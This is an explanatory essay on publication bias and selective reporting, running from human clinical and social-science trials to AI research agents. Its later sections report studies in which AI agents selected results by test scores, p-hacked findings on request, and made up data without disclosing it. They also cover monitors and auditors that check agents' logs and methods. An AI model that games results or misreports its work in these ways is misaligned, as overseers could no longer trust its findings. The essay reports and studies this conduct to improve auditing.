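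For example, suppose the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, a safe model always leads to a favourable paper, and a dangerous one leads to a favourable paper half the time. Each favourable paper then doubles the odds that the model is safe. If the papers are independent, ten of them raise those odds to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1, and the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

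Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption common to all ten papers is false, and that in this case all ten would be favourable whatever the model was like. The probability of getting ten favourable papers from a dangerous model is

*0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1 ÷ 1,024) ≈ 0.101.*

For a safe model it is 1. The probability of danger is therefore 0.101 ÷ 1.101, or about 9%, which is roughly 90 times the earlier figure. Even an unlimited number of further papers of the same kind would leave it just above 9%. But if a single study of the assumption reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the probability of danger would fall to about 1%.

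Even 9% is optimistic, because real experiments on a safe model would sometimes go badly. Suppose a safe model leads to a favourable paper 90% of the time and a dangerous model does so 45% of the time. Each favourable paper is still twice as likely if the model is safe. But even if the assumption is sound, a safe model would lead to ten favourable papers in a row only 35% of the time. A perfect record is therefore evidence that the method may be unable to detect a problem. The probability of danger rises from 16% after five favourable papers to 20% after ten and 32% after twenty.

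Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues found this pattern in a model of police line-ups in *Too good to be true* (2016). They assumed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from a 50% chance of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses could raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

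In these models, an assumption is either sound or useless, but a real error might affect six papers out of ten, some more than others. The 10% is also only an illustration. Someone assessing real research would have to estimate the figure for every important assumption, including any that nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues trace overlaps between papers to agents with the same weights and training, human reviewers with the same biases, and common methods and concepts. Some are hard to find because a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them appear related. An assumption can also hold for one AI model and fail for the next. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

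Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an acknowledged assumption of this kind. Its first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. Many of the later claims depend on this one, as the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. Anthropic infers that certain kinds of misbehaviour are rare because it has not seen them and a model probably could not hide them. If the first claim is wrong, several of the others lose much of their support. Anthropic lists this possibility first among the report's limitations, so readers can take it into account.

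Knowing how someone selected the papers does not solve this problem, because it exists even without selection. Basing the assessment on a few key papers would make their connections easier to trace. But if an AI agent picks them, people have to trust its judgement about which papers matter, and it could leave out an important one. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could instead write a few new papers that condense the whole literature. A second agent would read only those and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and its success would measure how much the new papers had preserved. This would give human reviewers less to read, but it would not expose an error common to all the originals, because a good summary would reproduce it.

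### What the calculations take for granted

Every calculation above uses probabilities that nobody knows for a real AI system. The three passes were strong evidence because an unsafe model passed only 30% of the time. If it passed 80% of the time, three passes would favour "safe" by only 1.4 to 1. An unsafe model that could recognise tests and behave well in them might pass every one. Developers can train faults into a model on purpose and measure how often it passes, but a fault that arose by itself might be harder to detect.

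The calculations also largely leave out who decides which experiments to run. Schöppl models this separately in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*. In some simulations, an industry hides unfavourable results from its private research, and in others it directs scientists towards experiments from which they are unlikely to learn much. Schöppl concludes that industry influence is a plausible threat to scientists' collective reasoning even under very optimistic assumptions. Knowing the selection rule would help with the hidden results, but even publishing every experiment in full would not make the uninformative ones more useful.

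In all these examples, the reader already has the right question in mind. The reader can't use Bayes' rule to assess a danger that nobody has thought of, because there are no odds to update.

Even for a familiar question, a reader who wants to correct for missing results needs to know roughly how many there are. The first example gave the number, seven failures out of ten tests, but in real research someone has to find it.

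## How much human research goes unreported, and has registration fixed it?

Published studies can't show how many others went unreported. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal (1979), in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*, described the worst case. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. If every hypothesis in a field is false, about 5% of studies will still produce significant results by chance. If journals print only those, and the other 95% stay in researchers' file drawers, every published finding is wrong, even though each paper reports its own data accurately.

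### Rosenthal's fail-safe number

Rosenthal could not count the hidden studies, so he calculated how many it would take to overturn a published finding. The calculation starts by converting each study's result to a z-score, which measures how far the result is from zero compared with the random error one would expect. For *k* studies, the combined score is

*combined z = (sum of the z-scores) ÷ √k.*

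A combined score above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level, if researchers predicted the direction of the effect in advance. Now add X hidden studies whose scores average zero. The sum stays the same, but the divisor grows to √(k + X). The fail-safe number is the X that brings the combined score down to 1.645:

*X = (sum of the z-scores)² ÷ 2.706 − k.*

For example, five published studies with a score of 2 each have a fail-safe number of 100 ÷ 2.706 − 5, or about 32. Rosenthal suggested that a finding is reasonably safe if its fail-safe number is above 5k + 10, where k is the number of published studies. The threshold for five studies is 35, so these fall just short. Ten such studies have a fail-safe number of 138, well above their threshold of 60. The Penn State course notes *File Drawer Effect* quote Rosenthal's "cheering lesson" that a large enough body of studies can rule out the file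 drawer as an explanation.

Critics object to the assumption that the unpublished studies average zero. If journals take the successes, the studies left unpublished are worse than average. In Rosenthal's worst case, 100 studies of a useless treatment would produce about five significant results, with an average score of about 2.06. Since all 100 average zero, the other 95 must average about −0.11. The formula gives the five published studies a fail-safe number of 34, but adding about 20 of those 95 unpublished studies would be enough to make the combined result non-significant.

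A more basic problem is that the fail-safe number estimates how many hidden studies it would take to overturn a finding, not how many exist. *Assessing robustness against potential publication bias in Activation Likelihood Estimation (ALE) meta-analyses*, a paper on brain imaging, accepts this and recommends the number only as a measure of robustness. Statisticians have invented many other tests that look for signs of missing studies in the published ones. According to Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, none of these tests can reliably detect the bias or rule it out. Rosenthal co-wrote that paper, which took a more direct approach.

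### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Measuring the file drawer directly requires a list of studies made before anyone knew the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one for new drugs, because companies must register with it every trial they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug. Each trial's plan must specify how the company will collect and analyse the data, including the primary outcome, the measure that decides whether the trial succeeded. The company later submits the results of that analysis and the raw data, and FDA statisticians check them.

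Turner and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for a journal article on each trial. When they found nothing in databases or reference lists, they contacted the manufacturer, and finally sent it a certified letter with a deadline. They then compared each article with the FDA's verdict on the trial.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article |
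|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all 51 articles would have found that 94% of the trials succeeded. According to the FDA, 51% did.

In the 11 trials that journals presented as positive, contrary to the FDA's verdict, the drug had shown no significant benefit on the primary outcome. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and two gave more prominence to a better result. Rerunning the calculations would not expose this, so a reader would need the trial's original plan.

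The drugs still beat the placebo in the full data, but their average benefit was 0.31 standard deviations. The average in the journals was 0.41, about a third too high. The unpublished trials had roughly as many patients as the published ones, so they probably did not go unpublished for being too small. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had never submitted them or the journals had rejected them.

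### Where the null results go

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, separated those two explanations by studying Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a US programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. TESS had accepted about 23% of proposals since 2010 and requires a sample large enough to detect the expected effect, so these were fairly good studies. Its archive listed all of them.

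Franco and colleagues traced what happened to 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012 and emailed the researchers when they could find no paper. They called a result strong if the data supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, and null if the data supported few or none.

| Result | Never written up | Written up but unpublished | Published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 | 31 | 56 | 91 |
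| Mixed | 10 | 32 | 40 | 82 |
| Null | 31 | 7 | 10 | 48 |

Once a paper was written, its result made little difference to whether it was published. Journals published 10 of the 17 papers with null results (59%) and 56 of the 87 with strong ones (64%). Most of the null results went unpublished because nobody wrote them up, so peer review could not have corrected this.

Journals may still bear some of the responsibility. Of 26 researchers who explained why they had not written up a null result, 15 thought it had no chance of publication. Nine had prioritized other projects. The remaining two left their null TESS results unpublished but later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

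The researchers' pessimism has some basis. *The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra) reports an experiment in which economists judged descriptions of studies that differed only in whether the result was null. They rated the null versions as less publishable, less important, lower in quality and less precise, although the precision was the same. Journal editors showed about as much of this bias as PhD students.

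There are signs of improvement. In *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025) followed later TESS projects and found that researchers were still less likely to write up null results than other results, but the gap was substantially smaller than in the previous decade.

TESS is a small and unusual programme, but *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) covers a whole discipline. The study used a language model to read about 100,000 political science articles from 2010 to 2024. Among those that used statistics, 94% reported a significant result in the abstract and fewer than 2% reported only null results.

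Briggs and colleagues have no list of the studies that political scientists began, so they estimate how many null results there should have been. They assume that three quarters of hypotheses are true and that a test detects a true effect 25% of the time, which is an estimate from earlier research on political science. A test of a false hypothesis comes out significant 5% of the time. The share of tests with a null result should then be

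*1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80.*

If a study makes five independent tests, each with an 80% chance of a null result, all five will be null about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Briggs and colleagues calculate that, to match the abstracts they found, such a study must have only about a 4% chance of producing a published abstract that mentions any of its null results. The exact figure depends on the assumptions, but this filtering of null results remained strong under every plausible set they tried. It includes everything that happens between the test and the journal, such as authors who keep analysing the data until something is significant.

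Null results do not always go unreported. *Characterizing the File Drawer*, an analysis of trials of programmes for parents, found that researchers wrote up null results on children's test scores at high rates.

### How registration works

Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials only because they had the regulator's files. For the older drugs, they used paper copies that other colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. Public registration is meant to give everyone a list of the trials that were started.

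Researchers create an entry in a public database before a trial enrols its first patient. The largest such database is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government launched in 2000. The entry records the trial's purpose and design, who can take part, where it will run, and the primary and secondary outcomes. It has a number that readers can use to match it with later articles. Researchers can edit the entry, but the database keeps earlier versions, so anyone can check whether the outcomes have changed. After the trial, researchers can add the results to the entry, whether or not a journal accepts a paper.

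At first, few researchers registered their trials. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it at the start. The rule took effect in 2005, and the rate of registration rose by 73% within five months, according to Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*.

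A journal has no power over a company that does not want to publish. The US Congress addressed this in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which requires registration of most drug and medical device trials after the earliest stage of testing. Those responsible for a trial must also post basic results, usually within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome, and the FDA can fine them if they don't.

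Compliance has been patchy. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review of earlier surveys, estimates that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Many journals that officially support the 2005 rule still publish trials that were registered late or never. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the government had left more than $5 billion in fines under the law uncollected, which they blamed on a lack of political will.

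Economics has no comparable law. *Research Registries*, by Abrams, Libgober and List, reports that researchers left more than 90% of the field's randomised trials unregistered. Only half of the registrations came before the trial began, and a late registration offers much less protection because the researchers may already have seen some of the data.

### Large heart trials before and after 2000

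If researchers used to pick their outcomes after seeing the data, registration should lead to fewer positive results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

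In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, almost half of the trials could have reported a success, not far below the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered explanations for the decline other than registration. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), so the decline probably didn't happen because later trials compared new treatments with effective older ones. Unpublished trials probably had little to do with it, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. Routine care for heart patients improved over the period, which makes it harder for any added treatment to show a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain part of the decline, and they say they can't show that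 registration caused it.

The trials' dates are another reason for caution. In this sample, all the trials published after 2000 were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around then. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist, so many of them must have registered partway through. That could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it is a weaker safeguard than what journals now require.

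*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found no such decline in trials of new cancer drugs. Registered trials were as likely to favour the new drug as unregistered ones, even after the researchers adjusted for sample size and industry funding. They suggest that companies may have been quicker to register trials they expected to go well. If so, comparing registered with unregistered trials would understate the effect of mandatory registration.

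### The newer antidepressants

Better evidence comes from the 2022 paper by Turner and colleagues, which repeated the original study with four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA considered 15 of the 30 trials positive and 15 negative. Journals accurately reported all the positive trials and seven of the negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs on a slightly revised count). Published articles still exaggerated the drugs' benefit, but by about half as much as before.

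Six of the eight remaining negative trials never appeared in a journal. Turner and colleagues list no public registry number for any of them, and every trial that did have a number appeared in some form. This is consistent with registration making trials harder to hide. But five of the six tested the same drug, so the pattern could equally reflect the practices of one or two companies. Lawsuits and bad publicity had also pressured antidepressant makers, and Turner and colleagues think reporting might have improved substantially without the new rules.

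The other two negative trials both had public registry numbers, but the manufacturer's article still made their results look better than they were. Neither trial had found a significant benefit. The article combined them and used a different method from the planned one to handle patients who had dropped out. The combined result was significant and appeared in the abstract, while the separate, non-significant results began on the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the planned method, the benefit was small and not significant (p = 0.27).

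Changes of this kind are common and are known as outcome switching. *The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)*, a review of research practices, describes it as well documented in medical trials and other fields. A registry allows readers to catch the change if the entry was specific and they take the trouble to compare it with the article, but it does not prevent outcome switching.

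### What is missing from the economics registry

In *Beyond Publication Bias* (2026), Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues identified 5,048 separate hypotheses in 317 trials that economists had registered between 2015 and 2017. Eight or nine years later, they found public results for only 42% of the hypotheses. When they excluded hypotheses that the researchers had modified since registration, the figure fell to 29%.

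One might expect the available results to be mostly positive, with the null ones in the drawer. In fact, 64% of the available results were null. So economists who register their trials do publish null results, and something else must explain much of the silence. Authors of 48 trials gave reasons for 653 missing hypotheses:

| Reason | Share of explained hypotheses |
|---|---|
| The programme under study failed or never took place | 18% |
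| It took place, but the researchers collected no data | 31% |
| The data were bad | 6% |
| The researchers have data but have not finished the analysis | 20% |
| There were too few data to detect an effect | 19% |
| The authors disagree that a result is missing or that the hypothesis was theirs | 5% |

These are the authors' own accounts, and they cover only a minority of the missing hypotheses. But they suggest that a large part of this file drawer is studies that went wrong or stalled and have no result to hide, so treating every unreported entry as a concealed failure would be an overcorrection.

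Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues then tested, in an experiment, what would persuade authors to report. One group received an email that encouraged them to report, with a blank form for the results. A second group received a form that the team had filled in with every result it could find, leaving gaps for the rest. A third group received the pre-filled form and an offer of $1,500 or 30 hours of a research assistant's time.

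The blank form produced no new results, while the completed form led authors to supply about 10% of the missing results and explain roughly another 16%. Offering help did not increase this further. More than half of the newly supplied results were already public, but were so hard to find that the team had missed them. Authors seem to have needed someone to read their entry closely enough to ask about particular gaps.

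### Accepting a paper before the results exist

Journals can still reject a registered study because of its result. A format called the registered report prevents this. Researchers send a journal their question and methods before they collect any data, so reviewers can ask for changes while there is still time to make them. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. More than 300 journals offered the format by late 2021, although the major medical journals have been slow to adopt it.

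The best-known evidence that research goes unreported comes from psychology, where Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found in 2021 that 96% of ordinary articles reported a positive result, compared with 44% of registered reports, as Briggs and colleagues recount.

One weakness of this comparison is that authors choose the format. They may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they think are likely to fail, such as a surprising claim they want to retest. Registered reports would then contain fewer positive results even if ordinary journals had no bias. Settling how much of the gap is due to the format would require assigning studies to the two formats at random.

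But riskier hypotheses can explain only why 44% is low, and 96% is implausibly high whatever the reason for the 44%. Suppose that nine in ten of psychologists' hypotheses are true and that their studies detect a true effect 90% of the time, which is generous. The share of positive results should then be

*(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.815.*

Without selection, the ordinary articles could reach a 96% success rate only if nearly every hypothesis were true and nearly every study detected it. So part of that rate must come from selection, either of whole studies or of analyses within them.

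*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary articles on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity. This is some evidence against another worry, that journals might fill up with careful but dull papers.

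Registration alone seems to be associated with a smaller change. Briggs and colleagues found that 6.3% of preregistered articles in political science reported only null results in the abstract, compared with 1.7% of all articles that used statistics. They warn that researchers who register voluntarily may differ from the rest, so mandatory registration might not have the same effect.

### Studies that nobody proposed

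Section one distinguished R, the set of reported results, from Q, the set of questions that bear on a decision. A registry adds a third set, the studies that someone began. People can compare R with the registry to find unreported studies and calculate their share of the total, as Turner and colleagues did with the FDA's files. But even if every registered study were reported in full, the comparison would not show how much of Q those studies cover.

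For example, Turner and colleagues looked at trials of short-term treatment. Accurate articles on all 74 trials would have given doctors a better estimate of how well the drugs work in the short term, but patients could not have learned from them what to expect after ten years of taking one. If nobody proposes a ten-year trial, perhaps because the companies that could pay for it prefer other topics, the registry will have no overdue entry for it.

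Registered reports have the same limit. Reviewers consider the question as well as the methods, and they can tell an author that a question is trivial or suggest a better one, but they see only the proposals that authors send them.

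## What happens to failed experiments when AI agents do the research?

Studies are expensive, which limits how many failed ones people can leave unreported. Hardly any company could afford to run 20 large drug trials and publish only the luckiest result. An AI agent can run far more analyses for much less money. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), agents analysed survey and health data. Each agent tried about 100 analyses in roughly 15 minutes, at a cost of $1.68, and then reported one.

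### How luck accumulates

Suppose an agent runs 20 independent tests for effects that don't exist, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. The chance that at least one test comes out significant is

*1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.*

With 100 tests, it is over 99%.

Picking the highest score has a similar effect. Suppose an agent tries 150 training methods that are all equally good, and random error in the scoring has a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high, so the winning method will seem about 5 points better than it is. If the methods' true quality varies about as much as the random error, about half of the winner's apparent lead over the average method is real. Each winner in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* came from about 150 candidates. Scoring the winner again on new test cases removes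 the bias, as long as nobody uses the new scores to pick a different winner.

Small tests make this worse. In one run that *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examines, an agent was trying to improve how well a model follows instructions. The original model scored 0.47. On a 50-item test, the agent got 0.52, but the standard error with so few items was 0.07, so the gain could easily have been chance. When the agent switched to the full 541-item test, none of its retrained models beat the original. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) warns that once a method is strong, the differences between an agent's new candidates are often no larger than the noise.

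### Which attempt does the system report?

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether AI research systems choose results in this way. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems from 2025 that take a project from an idea to a finished paper. Both ran on models that are now well out of date.

The researchers invented a task so that the models could not have seen it in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes that a hidden rule accepts or rejects. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The system has to train a classifier to predict whether the rule accepts a row.

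Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit a model on the training data, compare versions of it on the validation data, and use the test data once, at the end, to measure how good the chosen version is. If they choose the version with the best test score, they can no longer trust that score.

Luo and colleagues took 20 projects and picked five attempts from each that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then copied each set and reversed the test scores, so that the best attempt on the other two measures had the worst test score. For each project, they ran the system's selection step ten times on the original set and ten times on the altered one. A system that ignored the test scores would choose the same attempts from both.

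| System and test scores | Chose the attempt with the best training and validation scores | Chose the attempt with the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores. This required no intent to deceive, because their designers had let the selecting component see the scores. Hiding them would be an easy fix. The harm in this experiment would also be small. For a classifier that is right about 80% of the time, picking the best of five equally good attempts on 10,000 test items inflates the score by at most about half a percentage point. With 150 attempts and 200 test items, the inflation could reach 7 points.

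Luo and colleagues looked for other faults and found some of them. When asked to choose four of 20 benchmarks, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of runs, regardless of difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly until it saw the best previous score on each benchmark, and then 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five levels. Neither system trained on the test data, and the researchers found no sign that either one deliberately reported the more flattering of two measures. But in five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and its scores reached 100% on a task where wrong labels should have kept them to about 70% or 80%. Some of the resulting papers did not mention the change.

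For each of the four faults, the researchers then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. For selective reporting, the logs and code helped it catch 67% of cases instead of 32%, while false alarms hardly changed (27% and 25%). Luo and colleagues had planted some of the other faults by hand, and a newer auditor might make better use of the logs. A better auditor would help less with the paper alone, because a paper that leaves out failed attempts contains little evidence of them.

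### Newer agents

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave recent agents data from an imaginary trial of an employment programme. The trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and health, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The researchers asked the agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them explore the data.

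A test chosen in advance would have come out significant 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. If the 18 measurements were independent, testing each one once would give at least one significant result about 60% of the time, so the agents with rates above that presumably also varied the subgroups or the statistical controls.

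The analyses the agents chose were individually sound. When the researchers reran them on new data with no effect, the results were significant 4% to 6% of the time, as they should be for a valid test, so a reviewer who checked the method would have approved it.

The agents were asked for a finding and told to discuss how exploratory it was. They may behave differently with other instructions or data. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to lead with the most striking of about 30 results and showed no sign of selection. GPT-6.1-Sol was about twice as likely to report its analysis when the data made the result look significant.

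Agents also select among training runs. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a case study by Owen in which agents made many nearly identical runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection in passing or not at all, and without it little of the claimed improvement remained.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied 135 papers by nine AI agents, 114 of which an AI judge had failed for lack of integrity. They checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. So an auditor who only confirms that a number appears somewhere in the files would miss most of these errors. The overall failure rate is less certain, because a second AI judge passed twice as many papers as the first in a sample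 of 30.

### Many AI analysts, one dataset

Selection is possible because most datasets can reasonably be analyzed in more than one way. In an earlier project, 73 teams of human researchers used the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Such projects are rare because they need dozens of teams, but AI agents make them easy to run.

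*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports about 5,000 analyses by AI agents using four models. The agents studied whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more TV news have policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely. On every dataset, agents with the same question disagreed about whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. Even among the TV news analyses that an AI auditor had approved, the direction of the effect varied.

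The researchers also varied the instructions, from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging the agent to search for supporting results. Between these extremes, the share of reports supporting the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points for TV news and 66 for programming. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible had a modest effect. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive instructions and 21% of those with the sceptical ones. These rejections reduced the difference in support for the hypothesis but did not eliminate it.

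Miao and colleagues gave AI agents opposing opinions on a question and told them all to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for a particular result. On immigration and welfare, the gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real link. Across four such questions, an AI reviewer checking for major errors passed 137 of the 160 final reports (86%). Human experts examined summaries of 40 analyses without knowing the agent's assigned opinion, and at least two of three experts passed 31 of them (78%).

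Because the agents logged everything, Miao and colleagues could see when the groups diverged. Their results were nearly the same in the first of ten rounds, but the agents tried different analyses in later rounds. For example, agents with pro-immigration views were more likely than those with anti-immigration views to measure the arrival of new immigrants, which tends to give more positive results, and less likely to measure the number already living in a country, which tends to give more negative ones. At the end, agents on each side picked a final analysis that fitted their opinion better than their average analysis did.

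This effect of opinions may already be fading. Miao and colleagues mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment, they found the same pattern with that model but none with Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) also found that an anti-immigration prompt changed the methods of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but not their overall estimates or conclusions.

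Asking outright for supporting results still worked on one of the agents, Claude. When Alizadeh and colleagues told it to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its reports that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. The estimates hardly changed. Instead, Claude left out the rule it would otherwise have used to turn them into a verdict.

So the request probably matters more than any opinion the agent has been given. A developer who asks an agent for the best evidence that a new model is safe is making this kind of request, perhaps without wanting to be misled.

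### What agents learn from published research

Agents also learn from published papers and search them for ideas, but many failed experiments by human researchers never reached a journal. An agent that read only the published articles on older antidepressants would conclude that nearly all the trials had succeeded, when only about half had.

In alignment research, an agent might propose a way of making models more honest without finding out that several teams had tried it and given up. If enough agents try it again, one will succeed by luck, and that success may be the only attempt anyone publishes. An AI reviewer that learned from the same papers might also rate a success as more believable than a failure. None of the experiments above measured how large these effects are. They should be smaller if agents record their failures where later agents can search for them.

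### Opening the file drawer

Keeping such a record is much easier for agents than for people. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests storing agents' reasoning, data and code, at least temporarily, so that others can look for mistakes or fraud. The agent in *Beyond Final Scores* recorded what it changed, why, and the score for each of its 15 experiments, so anyone who reads its notes can see that the retraining failed. Franco and colleagues, by contrast, had to email social scientists to learn what had happened to their missing experiments.

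People won't have time to read the logs of hundreds of agents, so other agents will do most of the auditing. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested how well AI auditors could find errors planted in research reports. The auditors did better with DiscoveryAgent's organised records than with the records of two other systems. But in one of the harder cases, the planted error was the deletion of a warning that the same data was used both to choose a model and to evaluate it, and all three auditors missed it.

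Cheap analysis also makes it possible to show readers the whole range of results. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration data that had passed review, and 71% of them gave a negative estimate. Building such a collection cost about $100. They use it to calculate what they call an m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the reasonable analyses of the same data:

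*m = 2 × the share of analyses at least as far out in the same direction.*

If researchers reported typical analyses, about 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05. Among the human teams, 13.5% of all results and 40% of statistically significant results were below that threshold. The m-value depends on which analyses the agents produced, though rebuilding the collection of analyses with another company's model gave similar values.

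A result can be typical and still owe its place in the report to selection. Gunsilius and colleagues test for this directly, using the fact that researchers can reset an agent and run it again. They draw many smaller samples from the data and let the agent start afresh on each one. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong. The researchers compare how often the agent chooses its original analysis on samples where that analysis gives a low p-value with how often it does so overall:

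*λ = rate of choosing it when its p-value is low ÷ overall rate of choosing it*

*corrected p-value = λ × original p-value*

In one analysis of the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value of 0.0123. The reruns gave λ = 2.42, which raised the corrected p-value to 0.030, so the result was weaker but still significant. The analysis had an m-value of 0.23, so nothing about it looked unusual. In the imaginary employment trial, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positives from 98% to 5%.

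The correction took 640 reruns for each analysis. It gave no estimate for 19 of the 99 analyses because the agent never made its original choice again. The correction also misses real effects. When the researchers made the programme raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect 50% of the time, while a single test of employment, chosen in advance, detected it 79% of the time.

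### Fixing the plan in advance

Researchers who know what they want to test therefore do better to commit to it beforehand. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a form for experiments on how AI models behave, which is what much alignment research studies. Researchers would record the exact model version, its settings and the full wording of every prompt. They would also state the main outcome, the statistical test and what they will do if the model refuses to answer. They would label any analysis they had not planned as exploratory.

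To show why these details matter, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a later estimate. The results ranged from strong anchoring to the opposite effect, depending on the model, the prompt and other choices. A researcher could pick three models from different companies, truthfully report that all three showed the human bias, and leave out the versions where they didn't.

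Registration is easier to evade with AI models than with patients. A medical trial takes years and many people see it happen, but a researcher can run an experiment on a model in minutes and register the plan after seeing the result. On Vaccaro's form, researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether any early results influenced the hypothesis, but a dishonest researcher could lie.

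A system that controls the scoring depends less on the agents' honesty. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, the system froze each agent's description of its method under a permanent identifier before training. A monitoring model compared the description with the code and rejected the method if the two differed or an important detail was missing. Any later change to the code required new approval, and the scoring program did not score unapproved methods. The system then posted the original description with the score, so the agent could not rewrite its reasons to suit the result.

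This stops an agent from presenting a lucky result as one it predicted. The best of 150 scores can still be too high, but the scores go on a shared leaderboard, so readers who can see it know how many attempts to allow for.

### What a complete log omits

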